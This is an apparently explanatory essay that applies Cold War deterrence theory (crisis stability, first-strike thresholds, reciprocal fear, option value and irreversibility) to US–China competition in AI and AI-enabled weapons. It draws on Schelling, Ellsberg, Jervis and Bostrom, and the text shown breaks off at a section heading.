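# How irreversible, hard-to-defend weapons affect escalation between states competing in AI

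## Deterrence, first strikes and escalation: the ideas needed

Some weapons are almost impossible to defend against, and some do irreversible damage. If two rival states in a crisis each suspect the other of holding such a weapon, does either gain by striking first? Strategists have argued over versions of this question since 1945, mostly about nuclear weapons. The rivalry between the United States and China over artificial intelligence (AI) has revived it, because some researchers expect AI to speed up the invention of weapons, including biological ones.

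The weapons discussed here are hard to defend against, irreversible in their effects, or both. A weapon is hard to defend against if the target cannot prevent most of the damage, even with warning and preparation. For example, a city can do little to protect itself with half an hour's notice of a nuclear missile. An effect is irreversible if the attacker cannot recall, stop or repair it once it has begun. The spread of a contagious disease is irreversible in this sense, while a naval blockade is not, because the navy can lift it. Who gains by striking first depends largely on how the strike affects the other side's ability to retaliate, so neither property settles the question. Much of the vocabulary of nuclear strategy was developed to describe that effect.

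### Deterrence and the ability to hit back

Deterrence means discouraging an attack before it happens. Deterrence by punishment relies on the threat of retaliation. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), a paper on the race to build AI far beyond human ability, gives the typical example of the United States, which might well win an all-out war with China but will not risk losing a major American city to do so. Deterrence by denial works by making the attack unlikely to achieve its aim. An island that lines its beaches with mines and anti-ship missiles makes an invasion less likely to succeed, whether or not the island could retaliate afterwards. Denial is weak almost by definition against a hard-to-defend weapon, although an attacker can still miss its political aim even when the weapon works. Deterring the use of such weapons therefore depends mostly on punishment.

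Deterrence by punishment depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with unacceptable damage after absorbing a first strike. American submarines carrying Polaris missiles provided it in the 1960s, because planners believed that the Soviet Union could not find them. A disarming first strike is an attack meant to destroy that ability. In the early 1950s, such an attack looked feasible. Michael Gerson's history of the period, in Colby and Gerson's *Strategic Stability* (2013), describes a study that Albert Wohlstetter of the RAND Corporation led for the US Air Force. In a war, US bombers would fly to overseas bases within Soviet reach, where crews parked them close together and near the fuel tanks. Wohlstetter estimated that a Soviet attack with 120 bombs of 40 kilotons each would destroy 75 to 85 percent of the B-47 bombers sent there.

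Crisis stability means that neither side gains by attacking first in a crisis. Wohlstetter and his fellow strategist Bernard Brodie both explained it with the gunfight in Western films. Waiting is suicidal if the man who draws first kills the other and walks away, but if each can still shoot after being hit, drawing first is suicidal, and the same two men with the same guns have good reason not to draw.

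A state makes a pre-emptive attack because it believes the other side is about to attack, and a preventive attack because it expects the other side to be stronger later. The University of Illinois' *Some Nuclear War Terms and Definitions* also distinguishes the two by whether an attack is imminent. Both ideas appeared in American thinking in the 1950s. President Eisenhower told his senior military advisers that prudence would demand getting the bombers into the air as soon as they had notice of hostile Soviet action, which is pre-emption. In November 1950 the CIA attributed preventive reasoning to Moscow, warning that it might deliberately provoke a war when its relative strength peaked, which the agency expected around 1952.

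The fear of imminent attack that motivates a preemptive strike rests on warning signs and passes with the crisis, but the fear of later weakness that motivates a preventive strike can persist through years of calm because it rests on a forecast. Writers on AI do not always distinguish the two. For example, Katzke and Futerman call an attack on a rival's unfinished AI project "preemptive", though it would be preventive under the Illinois definition.

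### First use and the disarming first strike

First use means being the first to use a given kind of weapon, whatever the aim. A nuclear strike intended to disarm an opponent who has not yet used nuclear weapons is first use, but many first uses would not disarm an opponent. For example, NATO planned during the Cold War to halt a Soviet conventional invasion with battlefield nuclear weapons, and it could have carried out that plan without attacking any Soviet long-range bombers.

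Merging the two causes much confusion, and reference works do not fully resolve it because they define a first strike differently. The Council on Foreign Relations' *No First Use and Nuclear Weapons* defines it as an attack that seeks to disarm a nuclear-armed enemy before it can use its weapons. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *No-First-Use Policy Explained* defines it as an unprompted surprise attack, one of three things a no-first-use pledge would rule out, along with nuclear escalation in a conventional war and a nuclear reply to a non-nuclear attack. A surprise attack on cities alone would count as a first strike under the second definition but not the first.

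Eisenhower's war plan probably added to the confusion by combining the two. He told the Joint Chiefs of Staff in December 1954 that battlefield nuclear weapons would gain time in Europe while the Strategic Air Command, the American bomber force, flew off to "blunt" the Soviet threat, which, as Gerson points out, meant destroying Soviet nuclear forces before they could be launched. But a government can adopt one without the other. The Carnegie Endowment's *Do Unto Others* (2013) proposes a policy under which the United States could use nuclear weapons first only against threats to its own survival or that of its allies, and would not attempt disarming strikes against Russia or China.

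First use and disarming strikes also have different motives. According to the Belfer Center's *Utility Nuclear Weapons and Strategy No First Use*, nuclear-armed states that feel inferior in conventional forces, or fear becoming so, tend to keep the option of first use to compensate. This gives the weaker side a reason to threaten first use. A disarming strike appeals to a state that believes it has the strength and information to find and destroy its targets. Showing that a new weapon would tempt states into first use is therefore far from enough to show that it would tempt them into a disarming strike. A contagious agent, for example, would not destroy the enemy's missiles.

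### How a conflict escalates

Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict. *Back to the Brink*, from the Hague research centre HCSS, calls the first vertical escalation and the second horizontal. A border war escalates vertically when one side turns from artillery to nuclear weapons, and a clash at sea escalates horizontally when it spreads to satellites. Either kind tends to lead to further escalation, because once a crisis has begun, states treat not losing as a goal in itself.

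RAND's *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008) describes three mechanisms of escalation. In deliberate escalation, a government knowingly crosses a line, to win or to avoid losing. In inadvertent escalation, it acts on purpose but does not realise the other side will see the act as crossing a line. For example, it might bomb an air-defence radar to protect its pilots, and the enemy might conclude that its nuclear forces are next. Accidental escalation begins with something no leader ordered, such as a stray missile or a false reading on a screen.

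The last two can combine. In April 1958 the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, protested against American flights of nuclear-armed bombers over the Arctic. He said that meteors and electronic disturbances showed up on Soviet radars too. If Soviet bombers took off each time, he argued, the two air fleets would sight each other over the ice and each side would conclude that an attack had begun.

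CNAS (2024), from the Center for a New American Security in Washington, argues that truly inadvertent wars are rare and that few conflicts have broken out without policymakers' authorization. This does not rule out Gromyko's scenario, in which leaders could authorize every step and still be wrong about what the other side was doing.

### Where "strategic stability" came from

The idea grew out of the American fear of surprise attack. In *The Absolute Weapon* (1946), Brodie treated the bomb as a threat to cities and saw little use in surprise, since the victim would retaliate in kind. William Borden, in a book published the same year, expected a "war-between-the-bases", in which the winner would destroy the other side's air forces at the outset and could attack the cities later. With Pearl Harbor a recent memory, American officials worried more about Borden's war, despite their lead in numbers.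 In 1953 the United States had 1,169 atomic weapons and the Soviet Union 120, but the American weapons were kept at a handful of sites and depended on crowded airfields.

Making those forces safer would take years. In the meantime, according to Colby and Gerson's volume, Washington planned to launch its bombers on sufficient warning of a Soviet attack, before Soviet bombs could destroy them on the ground. The idea of stability took shape when analysts supposed that Moscow might be reasoning the same way. If both sides had vulnerable forces and planned to go first on warning, each side's precautions would look to the other like the start of an attack. Fear of attack could then be the main reason to attack. Thomas Schelling, the economist who did the most to work this out, wrote that "we have to worry about his striking us to keep us from striking him".

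It followed, oddly, that each side should want the other's retaliatory forces to be safe. Eisenhower had come near this idea in 1955 with his "Open Skies" proposal, under which each superpower would let the other photograph its military sites from the air. The Soviet government refused, objecting that the photographs would also help in planning a surprise attack. A conference on surprise attack in Geneva in late 1958 also failed, because the Americans wanted to discuss inspection techniques and the Soviets wanted to discuss withdrawing troops and banning nuclear weapons from Germany. But preparing for it made American experts look at the problem from both sides, and their working group was among the first in government to use the word "stability", by which it meant "freedom from the threat of surprise attack".

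Schelling then sorted weapons by their effect on this balance. He called a weapon "good" if it could only hurt people and could not damage the other side's striking force, and "bad" if it could exploit the advantage of striking first and so created a temptation to do so. The labels describe a weapon's effect on stability, not its morality or the scale of the killing, so a monstrous weapon might count as "good".

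The theory calls for some care. Gerson observes that American analysts had little if any evidence of how Soviet leaders thought about nuclear weapons, and assumed that the other side saw things as they did. The theory's conclusion was also not obvious at the time. In 1955 a panel under James Killian, the president of MIT, foresaw a period in which each country could destroy the other regardless of who struck first. Later strategists would treat that condition as the hallmark of stability, but Killian's panel considered it a period of "instability" that was "fraught with danger", and urged the government to postpone it for as long as possible.

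In the *Soviet-United States Joint Statement* of 1 June 1990, published by the George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, the two superpowers agreed to seek further arms reductions that would "remove incentives for a nuclear first strike". The statement is fairly specific about what strategic stability would require, though it does not formally define the term. Both sides were to favour forces that could survive an attack, work out a suitable relationship between offensive and defensive weapons, and reduce the number of warheads concentrated on each missile. The reason for the last measure is that a missile with many warheads is a tempting target and can destroy several targets at once. The two sides also promised measures against a war caused by accident, miscalculation, terrorism or "unexpected technological breakthrough". Katzke and Futerman call this the only formal agreement on strategic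 stability to date.

The phrase has since taken on a looser meaning. When Xi Jinping met Donald Trump in November 2026, he spoke of building a "constructive China-US relationship of strategic stability". The Chinese scholars quoted in the Global Times article *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) took this to include trade and Taiwan. Two governments can therefore both endorse strategic stability without agreeing on anything about first strikes.

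### Competition in AI

The United States and China are competing for the lead in AI, with advanced chips as the main point of friction, and each must also reckon with weapons that the other's AI might help design. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives reasons to expect faster weapons research. It cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, more than half of whom saw at least a 50% chance that technology would advance over ten times faster in the five years after AI outperformed people at most tasks. Some analysts warn that AI could help states invent new biological weapons, and others that it could find the submarines and mobile launchers needed for a second strike. The political scientist James Fearon doubts the second danger because he expects countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Other sceptics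 note that brilliant ideas must still get through procurement and production. Rendall and colleagues reply that even an unjustified fear of a first strike might make states quick to attack. That seems right, though it means the danger depends partly on what leaders believe about AI, which is hard to observe. The paper also finds that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

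By early December 2026 the two governments had agreed to talk about such risks but had settled little. In September they established a dialogue on AI and agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical except that the White House writes "super intelligence" for AI. On 16 November Washington moved to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres abroad. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days later, it was still unclear what the incident channel would cover or how it would work, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, then announced that both leaders wanted a human involved in any major military operation, as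 AsiaOne reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China's account called for human control of AI but mentioned no limit on military systems, according to a Czech report, Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The report adds that Joe Biden and Xi had agreed in November 2024 to keep decisions on nuclear use in human hands. Beijing has since announced export controls on certain robots from 29 December, and *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026), a German investors' article citing Reuters, expects restrictions on some AI and biotechnology products to follow. The two presidents plan to meet again in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

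## Weapons without a defence: when vulnerability prevents war and when it invites attack

A state that cannot defend against a weapon may see attacking first as its only protection, because it can still try to destroy the weapon before the enemy uses it. The enemy may be thinking the same way, which gives the state a reason to act quickly. American officials reasoned this way almost as soon as they had the bomb. In 1947 an evaluation board of the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote that offensive measures would be "the only generally effective means of defense" in atomic war, as Gerson relates in Colby and Gerson's volume. Three years later NSC-68, the policy paper behind much of early Cold War strategy, warned that two large atomic arsenals might provoke a war instead of deterring one.

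This reasoning assumes that a first strike would destroy most of the enemy's weapons. That was a fair assumption in 1950, because the bombers stood on a few crowded airfields. But whether it holds depends much more on how exposed the weapons are than on whether cities have a defence.

### Defending people and defending weapons

An air force can hide its missiles or move them underground, and it can keep some of its bombers in flight, but no government can protect Chicago in these ways. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) used the city to show that the same defence can be worthless for people and excellent for weapons. A system with an even chance of saving Chicago from a large bomb would comfort few residents. If it gave a missile force the same odds, half the missiles would survive, which might be enough to retaliate. By the same logic, he thought 200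 bombers that were safe from attack might be worth as much as 2,000 with a one in ten chance of surviving.

A state can be unable to defend itself against a weapon and still be able to retaliate in kind after an attack.

The United States spent heavily on the ability to retaliate. Schelling's foreword to Colby and Gerson lists the main steps. The Air Force kept part of its bomber fleet in the air at all times. It replaced the Atlas and Titan missiles, which could take longer to fuel than a Soviet missile took to arrive, with the solid-fuelled Minuteman, kept ready in scattered, hardened silos. The Navy sent Polaris missiles to sea. None of these steps protected American cities from a missile already on its way.

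Large arsenals can also make a disarming strike harder. Suppose a state needs 100 surviving missiles to deter an attack, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying its target. In Schelling's arithmetic, an attacker facing 200 missiles must fire a little over 200 to leave fewer than 100. An attacker facing 400 must fire more than 800, and one facing 800 must fire more than 2,400. Two rivals with equal forces would therefore become harder to disarm as both arsenals grew, although each could do more damage to the other's cities.

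He warned that this was too simple to justify an arms race. It also depends on each missile carrying a single warhead. If each carried ten, an attacker with only 100 missiles could aim five warheads at each of 200 targets, and on the same odds about six targets would survive. Cities are equally exposed in both cases, but the temptation to strike first is much greater when each missile carries ten warheads.

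Secure forces on both sides do not prevent every kind of war. Some analysts worried about "too much stability", because a Soviet Union that no longer expected an American nuclear strike might feel free to invade Western Europe. Schelling recalls in the same foreword that the issue seemed to disappear after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. That may understate how long it lasted, since NATO kept planning for first use of nuclear weapons for decades. At most, then, undefended cities and secure forces discourage attacks large enough to trigger retaliation.

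### The threshold for striking first

A short calculation shows how the two kinds of vulnerability interact. Let F be a state's loss if it strikes first, S its loss if the rival strikes first, and p its estimate of the probability that the rival is about to strike. Count peace as a loss of zero. If the state waits, it loses S when the attack comes and nothing when it does not, so its expected loss is p × S. If it strikes, it loses F, mostly from the retaliation that survives. Striking first looks better when F is smaller than p × S, which means when

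p > F/S.

The closer the ratio F/S is to 1, the more sure a state must be that an attack is coming before it makes sense to strike first. Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, derived a more general version of this threshold at RAND and called it the "critical risk".

Two illustrations with invented numbers show the difference that surviving forces make:

- **Surviving retaliation.** The rival can hit back hard after absorbing a first strike, so F = 95 and S = 100. The threshold is 0.95, and a state that thinks an attack 90 percent likely still does better to wait.
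- **Vulnerable forces.** A first strike would destroy most of the rival's weapons, so F = 20 and S = 100. The threshold is 0.20, and a one in four chance of attack is reason enough to strike.

In both cases the state loses 100 if the rival strikes first, and its population has no defence. The cases differ only in how much of the rival's force survives to retaliate.

Making a weapon more destructive does not by itself move the threshold, because doubling both F and S leaves the ratio the same. But it widens the gap between waiting and striking. At p = 0.10, a state whose rival could still retaliate after a first strike is better off by 85 if it waits, and by 170 if every loss is twice as large. Ellsberg thought this gap also mattered, because leaders with more to lose from a strike would take more care to avoid false alarms, hasty decisions and unauthorised launches.

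Defending cities can make a first strike more attractive. Suppose a state can shoot down 50 warheads. That would hardly help against an attack with 1,000, but if the state struck first and only 60 enemy warheads survived, it could stop most of the retaliation. The defence lowers F far more than it lowers S, so the threshold falls. Schelling credits Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary for most of the 1960s, with persuading the Soviets of this, and the argument became the basis of the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. McNamara also told the Senate that he was pleased to see the Soviet Union building forces that could survive an American attack. When asked why he did not prefer a vulnerable enemy, he replied that the Soviets could not possibly think of attacking unless they feared an attack themselves.

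The same reasoning counts against some weapons that appear to strengthen deterrence. Ellsberg considered a plan to place American missiles in Europe at fixed, unprotected sites, from which they would be slow to launch. A well-planned Soviet attack would destroy nearly all of them, so they would add little to the Soviet loss from striking first but a great deal to the Soviet loss if the Americans struck first. The Soviet government would therefore need less evidence of an impending attack before striking made sense. The American government would too, because the new missiles would make an American first strike more effective. Submarines have roughly the opposite effect, since they can add to retaliation without having to strike first.

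Ellsberg's full version drops the simplifying assumption that peace brings no loss. If a state expects to lose L even without a nuclear war, for example through defeat in a conventional one, the threshold becomes (F − L)/(S − L). In the illustration where retaliatory forces survive, a state that expects to lose 90 without a nuclear war would have a threshold of only 5/10 = 0.50. An opponent's secure forces therefore do much less to discourage a first strike when a government sees peace as nearly as bad as nuclear war.

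No leader is likely to know F, S or p with any precision, and Ellsberg described the framework as a machine for asking useful questions. The inequality can also include other harms. For example, blowback from a weapon would add to F, and a state that struck on a false alarm would suffer F when waiting would have done it no harm.

### How fear raises the other side's fear

The two thresholds would matter less if p stayed low, but each side's estimate of p depends partly on what it thinks the other side fears. Schelling (1958) asked in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* whether two rational rivals could drive each other into a war that neither wanted. His example was a householder with a gun who meets an armed burglar downstairs. Neither wants to shoot, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows that the other knows this.

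Schelling found that, surprisingly, such fears do not feed on each other when the players are perfectly rational. In the version of the game in *The Strategy of Conflict*, each player scores 1 if nobody attacks, 0.5 for a successful surprise attack, −0.5 for suffering one, and 0 if both attack at once. Each also has some chance, known to both, of attacking when it should not, through irrationality or a mistake.

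If that chance is 20 percent on each side, waiting is worth 0.64 and attacking 0.40, so both wait. If it is 80 percent, waiting is worth 0.04 and attacking 0.10, so both attack. Attacking becomes the better choice above 50 percent. Below that, thinking longer about the other side's fears gives neither side a new reason to attack, because both can see that neither has enough reason to. Even if only one side has an 80 percent chance of attacking by mistake, the steadier side attacks in self-defence, and the unreliable side, expecting this, attacks too.

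Fears compound when people react to danger by becoming more likely to shoot, rather than by calculating whether to shoot. A frightened householder grips the gun more tightly, the burglar notices, and both become more dangerous. Governments can behave like this even if nobody panics. Schelling gave the example of a committee whose members need different amounts of evidence before they will vote for war. As the apparent danger rises, a majority for war becomes more likely.

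His main example was a warning system, which can mistake an incoming bomber for a seagull or a seagull for a bomber. Officers who fear a surprise attack will demand less evidence before they launch. This makes them less likely to miss a real attack but more likely to start a war over a seagull. The other side now faces a more dangerous opponent, so it has reason to require less evidence too. Both sides end up worse off, even though each adjustment is sensible on its own.

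Suppose each side has a 5 percent chance of attacking even when it feels safe, plus half the chance it assigns to an attack by the other. Each side's estimate of the chance that the other will attack then rises from 5 percent to 7.5 and then 8.75, and settles at 10. If each side adds nine-tenths instead of half, the estimates settle at 50 percent. With vulnerable forces, whose threshold was 20 percent, both sides would have reason to strike well before their estimates reached 50. If enough forces survived to retaliate, and the threshold was therefore 95 percent, both sides would be frightened but would still do better to wait. Ellsberg likewise suggested that reciprocal fear matters most when both sides' thresholds are low. Vulnerable forces probably also speed up the spiral, because a government that may lose its weapons within minutes cannot wait for better evidence.

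The two sides could in principle agree to make their alert systems less sensitive. If they were equally likely to attack deliberately, they might even do best with no warning system, provided that striking first by surprise did not bring too great an advantage. But as Schelling pointed out, neither side can see how much evidence the other's officers will require before acting on a warning. He thought it more practical to change things that both can observe. A state could visibly reduce its own ability to carry out a surprise attack, or a richer state could pay to improve its rival's radar.

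### Offence, defence and the security dilemma

In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis put these incentives into a more general theory of the security dilemma, the problem that a state's efforts to make itself safer often make its neighbours less safe. He argued that how severe the dilemma is depends on whether attacking is easier than defending, and on whether others can tell offensive preparations from defensive ones.

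"Easier" can mean that a state must spend more than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on attack, which makes arms races hard to escape. It can also mean that, with the forces that already exist, a state does better to attack first than to be attacked, which creates pressure to pre-empt. A country could be losing an expensive arms race and still have no reason to strike first in a crisis.

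Jervis combined the two variables into four situations:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive forces look alike** | Most dangerous. A state that only wants safety must arm as an aggressor would. | Arming still worries neighbours, but it protects the state more than it threatens them. |
| **Offensive and defensive forces look different** | Peaceful states can show their intentions, and an aggressor's build-up gives warning, but attack may still pay. | Safest. States can protect themselves without alarming anyone much. |

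Jervis's account of 1914 is probably the best evidence for the part of his argument about timing, because it compares armies and navies in the same crisis, serving the same governments with the same grievances. The European armies believed that whoever moved first could penetrate deep enough to disrupt the other side's mobilisation, so they rushed to attack. The navies knew that mines, submarines and coastal guns made it hopeless to attack a fleet in port, so they prepared to defend themselves. The comparison cannot establish that the pressure to move first caused the war, since Germany may have wanted to expand in any case. Jervis thought the belief that attackers had the advantage made war look like the best way both to expand and to avoid decline.

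Nuclear weapons fit awkwardly into the table. In the ordinary sense, attack has a complete advantage, because nobody can stop a large missile strike on cities. But Jervis concluded that secure retaliation had much the same effect as a strong defence, because an attack makes no sense if the attacker would be destroyed in turn. This view also reverses the usual labels. A submarine missile that can hit a city but is too inaccurate to destroy a silo is a defensive weapon, while a shield over one's own cities can be part of an offensive plan. It also matters where a weapon is vulnerable. A bomber invites attack if it is easy to destroy on its airfield, but not if it is easy to shoot down on its way to the target.

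### Can anyone measure the balance?

The theory is less useful because governments have a poor record of predicting whether attack or defence will have the advantage. Before 1914 most European leaders expected a short war that would reward the attacker, but trenches and machine guns gave the defence an overwhelming advantage. Britain and France therefore expected the defence to dominate the next war too, but in 1940 German forces defeated France in six weeks. Jervis accepted that there was no simple way to determine which side technology favoured, and noted that the advantage could shift within a single campaign.

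Whether a fleet threatens another country also depends on geography and politics. After the United States took the Philippines, neither it nor Japan could protect its Pacific territories without endangering the other's. The two governments eased the problem with a 1922 treaty, in which Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of the American one and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands, apart from Hawaii. Japan then had too few ships to win far from home, and the Americans lacked the bases to attack it easily. Both countries were safer even though the technology had not changed, so a measure of "the balance" based only on ships and guns would have missed the reason.

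These problems make the theory worse at predicting wars, but they do not make it useless. Leaders act on whether they believe striking first gives an advantage, so a mistaken belief can produce the same rush to attack as a correct one.

Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe pointed out in 2019 that the balance between attack and defence can change as both sides invest more in a technology, although analysts often describe a technology as permanently favouring one or the other. They were most interested in cases where investment helps the attacker at first and the defender later. For example, attackers can find gaps in a thinly held border until the defender has enough troops to cover all of it.

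Software flaws show the mechanism more exactly. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and the attacker and the defender each have the same independent chance of finding any one of them. The attacker can exploit only the flaws it finds and the defender misses. If each side finds 10 percent, the attacker can expect to have 9 usable flaws (100 × 0.1 × 0.9). If each finds half, the expected number rises to 25. It falls back to 9 if each finds 90 percent, and to about one at 99 percent. Someone who saw only the early stage would wrongly conclude that the technology would keep favouring attack.

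The pattern will not hold for every weapon, or for every target of the same weapon. In the missile arithmetic above, growth on both sides helped the forces survive but did not protect the cities. The first demonstration of a new weapon developed with AI is therefore a poor guide to the long-run balance between offence and defence. It would also be a mistake to count on the defence catching up, partly because a crisis might come before it does.

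### What a safe first strike would require

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, considers the case in which these conditions all turn out badly. It examines technologies that would probably devastate civilisation unless the world changed how it governed itself. Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output lasting over a decade. Madmen or terrorists could cause it if they obtained a weapon that is easy to make. In another scenario, which Bostrom calls "safe first strike", ordinary governments have the power to cause the destruction, and the technology gives them a strong reason to use it.

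Nuclear weapons might have been like this. Bostrom imagines that navies could easily track missile submarines, that one nuclear explosion could destroy other nuclear weapons over a much wider area, and that missile launches were very hard to detect. A state then could not hide its forces, would struggle to protect them by hardening or spacing them out, and could not launch them before the enemy's missiles landed. Whoever struck first would be left fairly unharmed, or might believe so. In the inequality, F would be close to zero and even a slight suspicion would exceed the threshold.

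The example shows that an attacker must defeat every method a state uses to protect its forces, because the state keeps its second-strike capability if even one of them works well enough. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) reports that Fearon doubts AI could make a disarming strike reliable, partly because he expects the defender to have decoys, unpredictable movement and alternative means of delivery to fall back on. The methods that existed during the Cold War were far from perfect, however. Keeping bombers in the air was expensive and increased the risk of accidents. Large numbers of silos protected one side's missiles but could give that side the means to disarm the other. The Soviet Union deployed road-mobile launchers for its long-range missiles only in 1985. According to Bostrom, most strategists date reasonably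 secure retaliation on both sides to the mid-1960s, about twenty years after the first bomb.

Those twenty years are a partial test of his argument. For some of them the United States had a large lead over a vulnerable opponent, and it did not attack. One reason may be that American officials rejected preventive war on principle. NSC-68 called it "generally unacceptable to Americans", as Colby and Gerson's volume records. Another is that F was probably never close to zero. The Killian panel expected a war with the Soviet Union to damage the United States severely even in the late 1950s, at the height of the American advantage. It thought the country would still emerge a "battered victor" if the Soviets attacked by surprise. The lack of an American attack is only weak evidence that vulnerable forces are safe, because Eisenhower intended to launch on warning of a Soviet attack and no such warning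 came.

A state might attack for economic gain as well as from fear. Bostrom imagines a world in which a large nuclear attack brings great economic gains, perhaps because new manufacturing methods have made land and raw materials much more valuable. Such gains would reduce F. If they exceeded the damage from retaliation, F would be negative, and a state would have reason to attack even if it were certain that its rival would not. Some scholars think that conquest is much less profitable in modern economies than it once was, and that this has helped to keep the peace. If so, part of the restraint of the nuclear age came from economics and could weaken without any change in the weapons.

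## Irreversible effects: why they can restrain a state or hurry it

The threshold for striking first depends on how large each loss would be, but not on whether a government can reverse its decision. A state often has reason to be cautious before giving an order it cannot take back, but it may also have reason to hurry if its rival is about to do something irreversible.

### Four meanings of "irreversible"

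Sometimes "irreversible" describes an order that nobody can recall. American bombers in the Cold War could fly towards the Soviet Union and would turn back unless their crews received a further order to attack. Long-range missiles kept on alert cannot be turned around or destroyed by remote command once launched. This gives a state reason to wait before launching them, because it cannot undo a mistaken launch.

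"Irreversible" can also describe damage that nobody can repair, such as the deaths caused by an attack on a port, even if the port itself can be rebuilt. A government has reason to wait before inflicting such damage, but reason to act early if it expects to suffer it, especially if it would lose its ability to retaliate.

A third meaning of "irreversible" is that a process continues by itself once started, like a forest fire. A state that starts such a process has little control over how far it spreads, which is a reason not to start it. But when another state starts one, it is easiest to stop while it is small. That favours acting early, though usually to contain the process, and attacking the state that started it may not slow it.

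Finally, a shift in power can be lasting. This is the clearest reason for haste, because a state that expects a permanent decline will have less to bargain with every year. Fear of such a decline is the usual motive for preventive attack, and the fear that a rival's lead in AI will become permanent is a recent example. A state that expects to rise would rather wait.

These meanings often come apart. A missile that lands in an empty desert was beyond recall, but it did no lasting damage.

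### The value of keeping options open

Economists developed the general case for waiting by studying whether to preserve wilderness. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a natural area when nobody knows how much people will later value it untouched. An owner who waits can still build next year, when she will know more, but if she builds now she can't undo it if she later learns that the land was worth more untouched. Waiting therefore has a value that a simple comparison of average costs and benefits leaves out, even for an owner who does not mind risk. Economists call this quasi-option value, or often just option value. The French economist Claude Henry reached a similar result in the same year.

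Launching a missile resembles building on the wilderness. In the following example, which is only illustrative, a state thinks there is a probability q that its rival is about to attack. It can wait, launch a strike that it cannot recall, or take a step that it can recall, such as putting its bombers in the air. The numbers are losses:

| | The attack is real | False alarm | Better than waiting when |
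|---|---|---|---|
| **Wait** | 100 | 0 | |
| **Irrevocable strike** | 40 | 60 | q > 0.50 |
| **Recallable step** | 40 | 5 | q > 0.08 |

Waiting has an expected loss of 100q. The strike has an expected loss of 40q + 60(1 − q), which is smaller than 100q only when q is above one half. The recallable step has an expected loss of 40q + 5(1 − q), which is smaller than 100q once q passes 5/65, or about 0.08. A state that can take back its precautions therefore has reason to act on much weaker evidence.

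The example favors the recallable step by assuming that it protects the state as well as a strike would. Suppose it protects less well, so the loss from a real attack is 55. Striking is then the best choice only when q is above 0.79, whereas without the recallable step the state would strike at any q above 0.50. Having an alternative makes a hasty strike less likely, even if the alternative works less well.

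The example also leaves out the rival's reaction, which is probably its most serious omission. At q = 0.10, the expected loss is 10 from waiting and 8.5 from the recallable step, so the step looks slightly better. But if the rival sees the bombers take off and the chance of an attack rises to 15 percent, the expected loss from the step becomes 10.25, and waiting would have been better. This was Gromyko's complaint about the Arctic flights. Repeated false alarms also matter, since twenty of them, at a loss of 5 each, equal the loss from one attack. And a recall order might not reach every crew.

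So far the state has learned nothing while it waits, although learning is the source of option value. Suppose that q is 0.60 and the state has no recallable step. Striking now has an expected loss of 48 and never striking has one of 60, so striking is better if those are the only choices. Now suppose that in an hour the state will know for certain whether the attack is real, and that it can still strike then, with a loss of 50 instead of 40 if the attack is real. Its expected loss from waiting is 0.60 × 50 = 30. This is 18 lower than the loss from striking now, because the state avoids starting a war over a false alarm. On these numbers, waiting is worthwhile as long as the delay does not raise the loss from a real attack above 80.

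A state whose forces would not survive the hour gets none of this benefit, so option value in a crisis depends on second-strike capability.

The result has limits even in economics. It is most secure for all-or-nothing choices, such as launching a missile. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, a paper from the research institute Resources for the Future, finds that it holds more widely than economists had generally recognised, provided that information is more valuable to a decision-maker who keeps more flexibility. It can fail when people are very reluctant to accept less now in return for more later. A larger difficulty for strategy is that a rival, unlike a wilderness, might use a state's hesitation to prepare.

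### When the rival's act cannot be undone

Option value is a reason to make the choice that leaves more choices open later, which sometimes means acting now. A government that limits pollution today can relax the limits if the ecosystem turns out to matter less than expected. If it does nothing and the ecosystem collapses, it can't reverse the loss.

A state can reason about its rival in the same way. If the rival's act could not be undone afterward, a state that waits until it is certain the act is coming may be too late to prevent it.

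In the illustrative example, suppose the rival's attack would do irreparable damage, so that a state that waits loses 580 instead of 100 if the attack is real. The value of q above which an irrevocable strike is better than waiting then falls from 0.50 to 0.10. If instead the state's own mistaken strike would do the irreparable damage, so that it loses 540 instead of 60 on a false alarm, the threshold rises to 0.90. If both changes apply, it returns to 0.50. They cancel exactly only because of the numbers chosen, but whether irreversibility favors waiting or striking depends on how much irreversible harm each mistake would do.

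The argument for haste also assumes that a strike would prevent the rival's act and that nothing done later would help. Both assumptions were doubtful in the Cuban missile crisis. In October 1962 American aircraft photographed Soviet missile sites under construction in Cuba, and several of President Kennedy's advisers wanted to bomb them before the missiles were ready. The general who would have commanded the air strike told Kennedy that even a successful strike would probably miss some missiles. Kennedy chose a blockade, which he could lift, tighten or follow with bombing.

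By 27 October the CIA judged that most of the medium-range missile sites were operational, so the supposed last chance to attack had passed. The next day the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles, and ships took them home. The deployment had looked final to some in Washington, but it was reversible. Kennedy's advisers did not know that Soviet troops on the island had short-range nuclear weapons to use against an invasion. One crisis that ended well, partly through luck, is limited evidence, but it suggests that leaders can mistake a deadline for a point of no return.

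### Why irreversible weapons make wars harder to end

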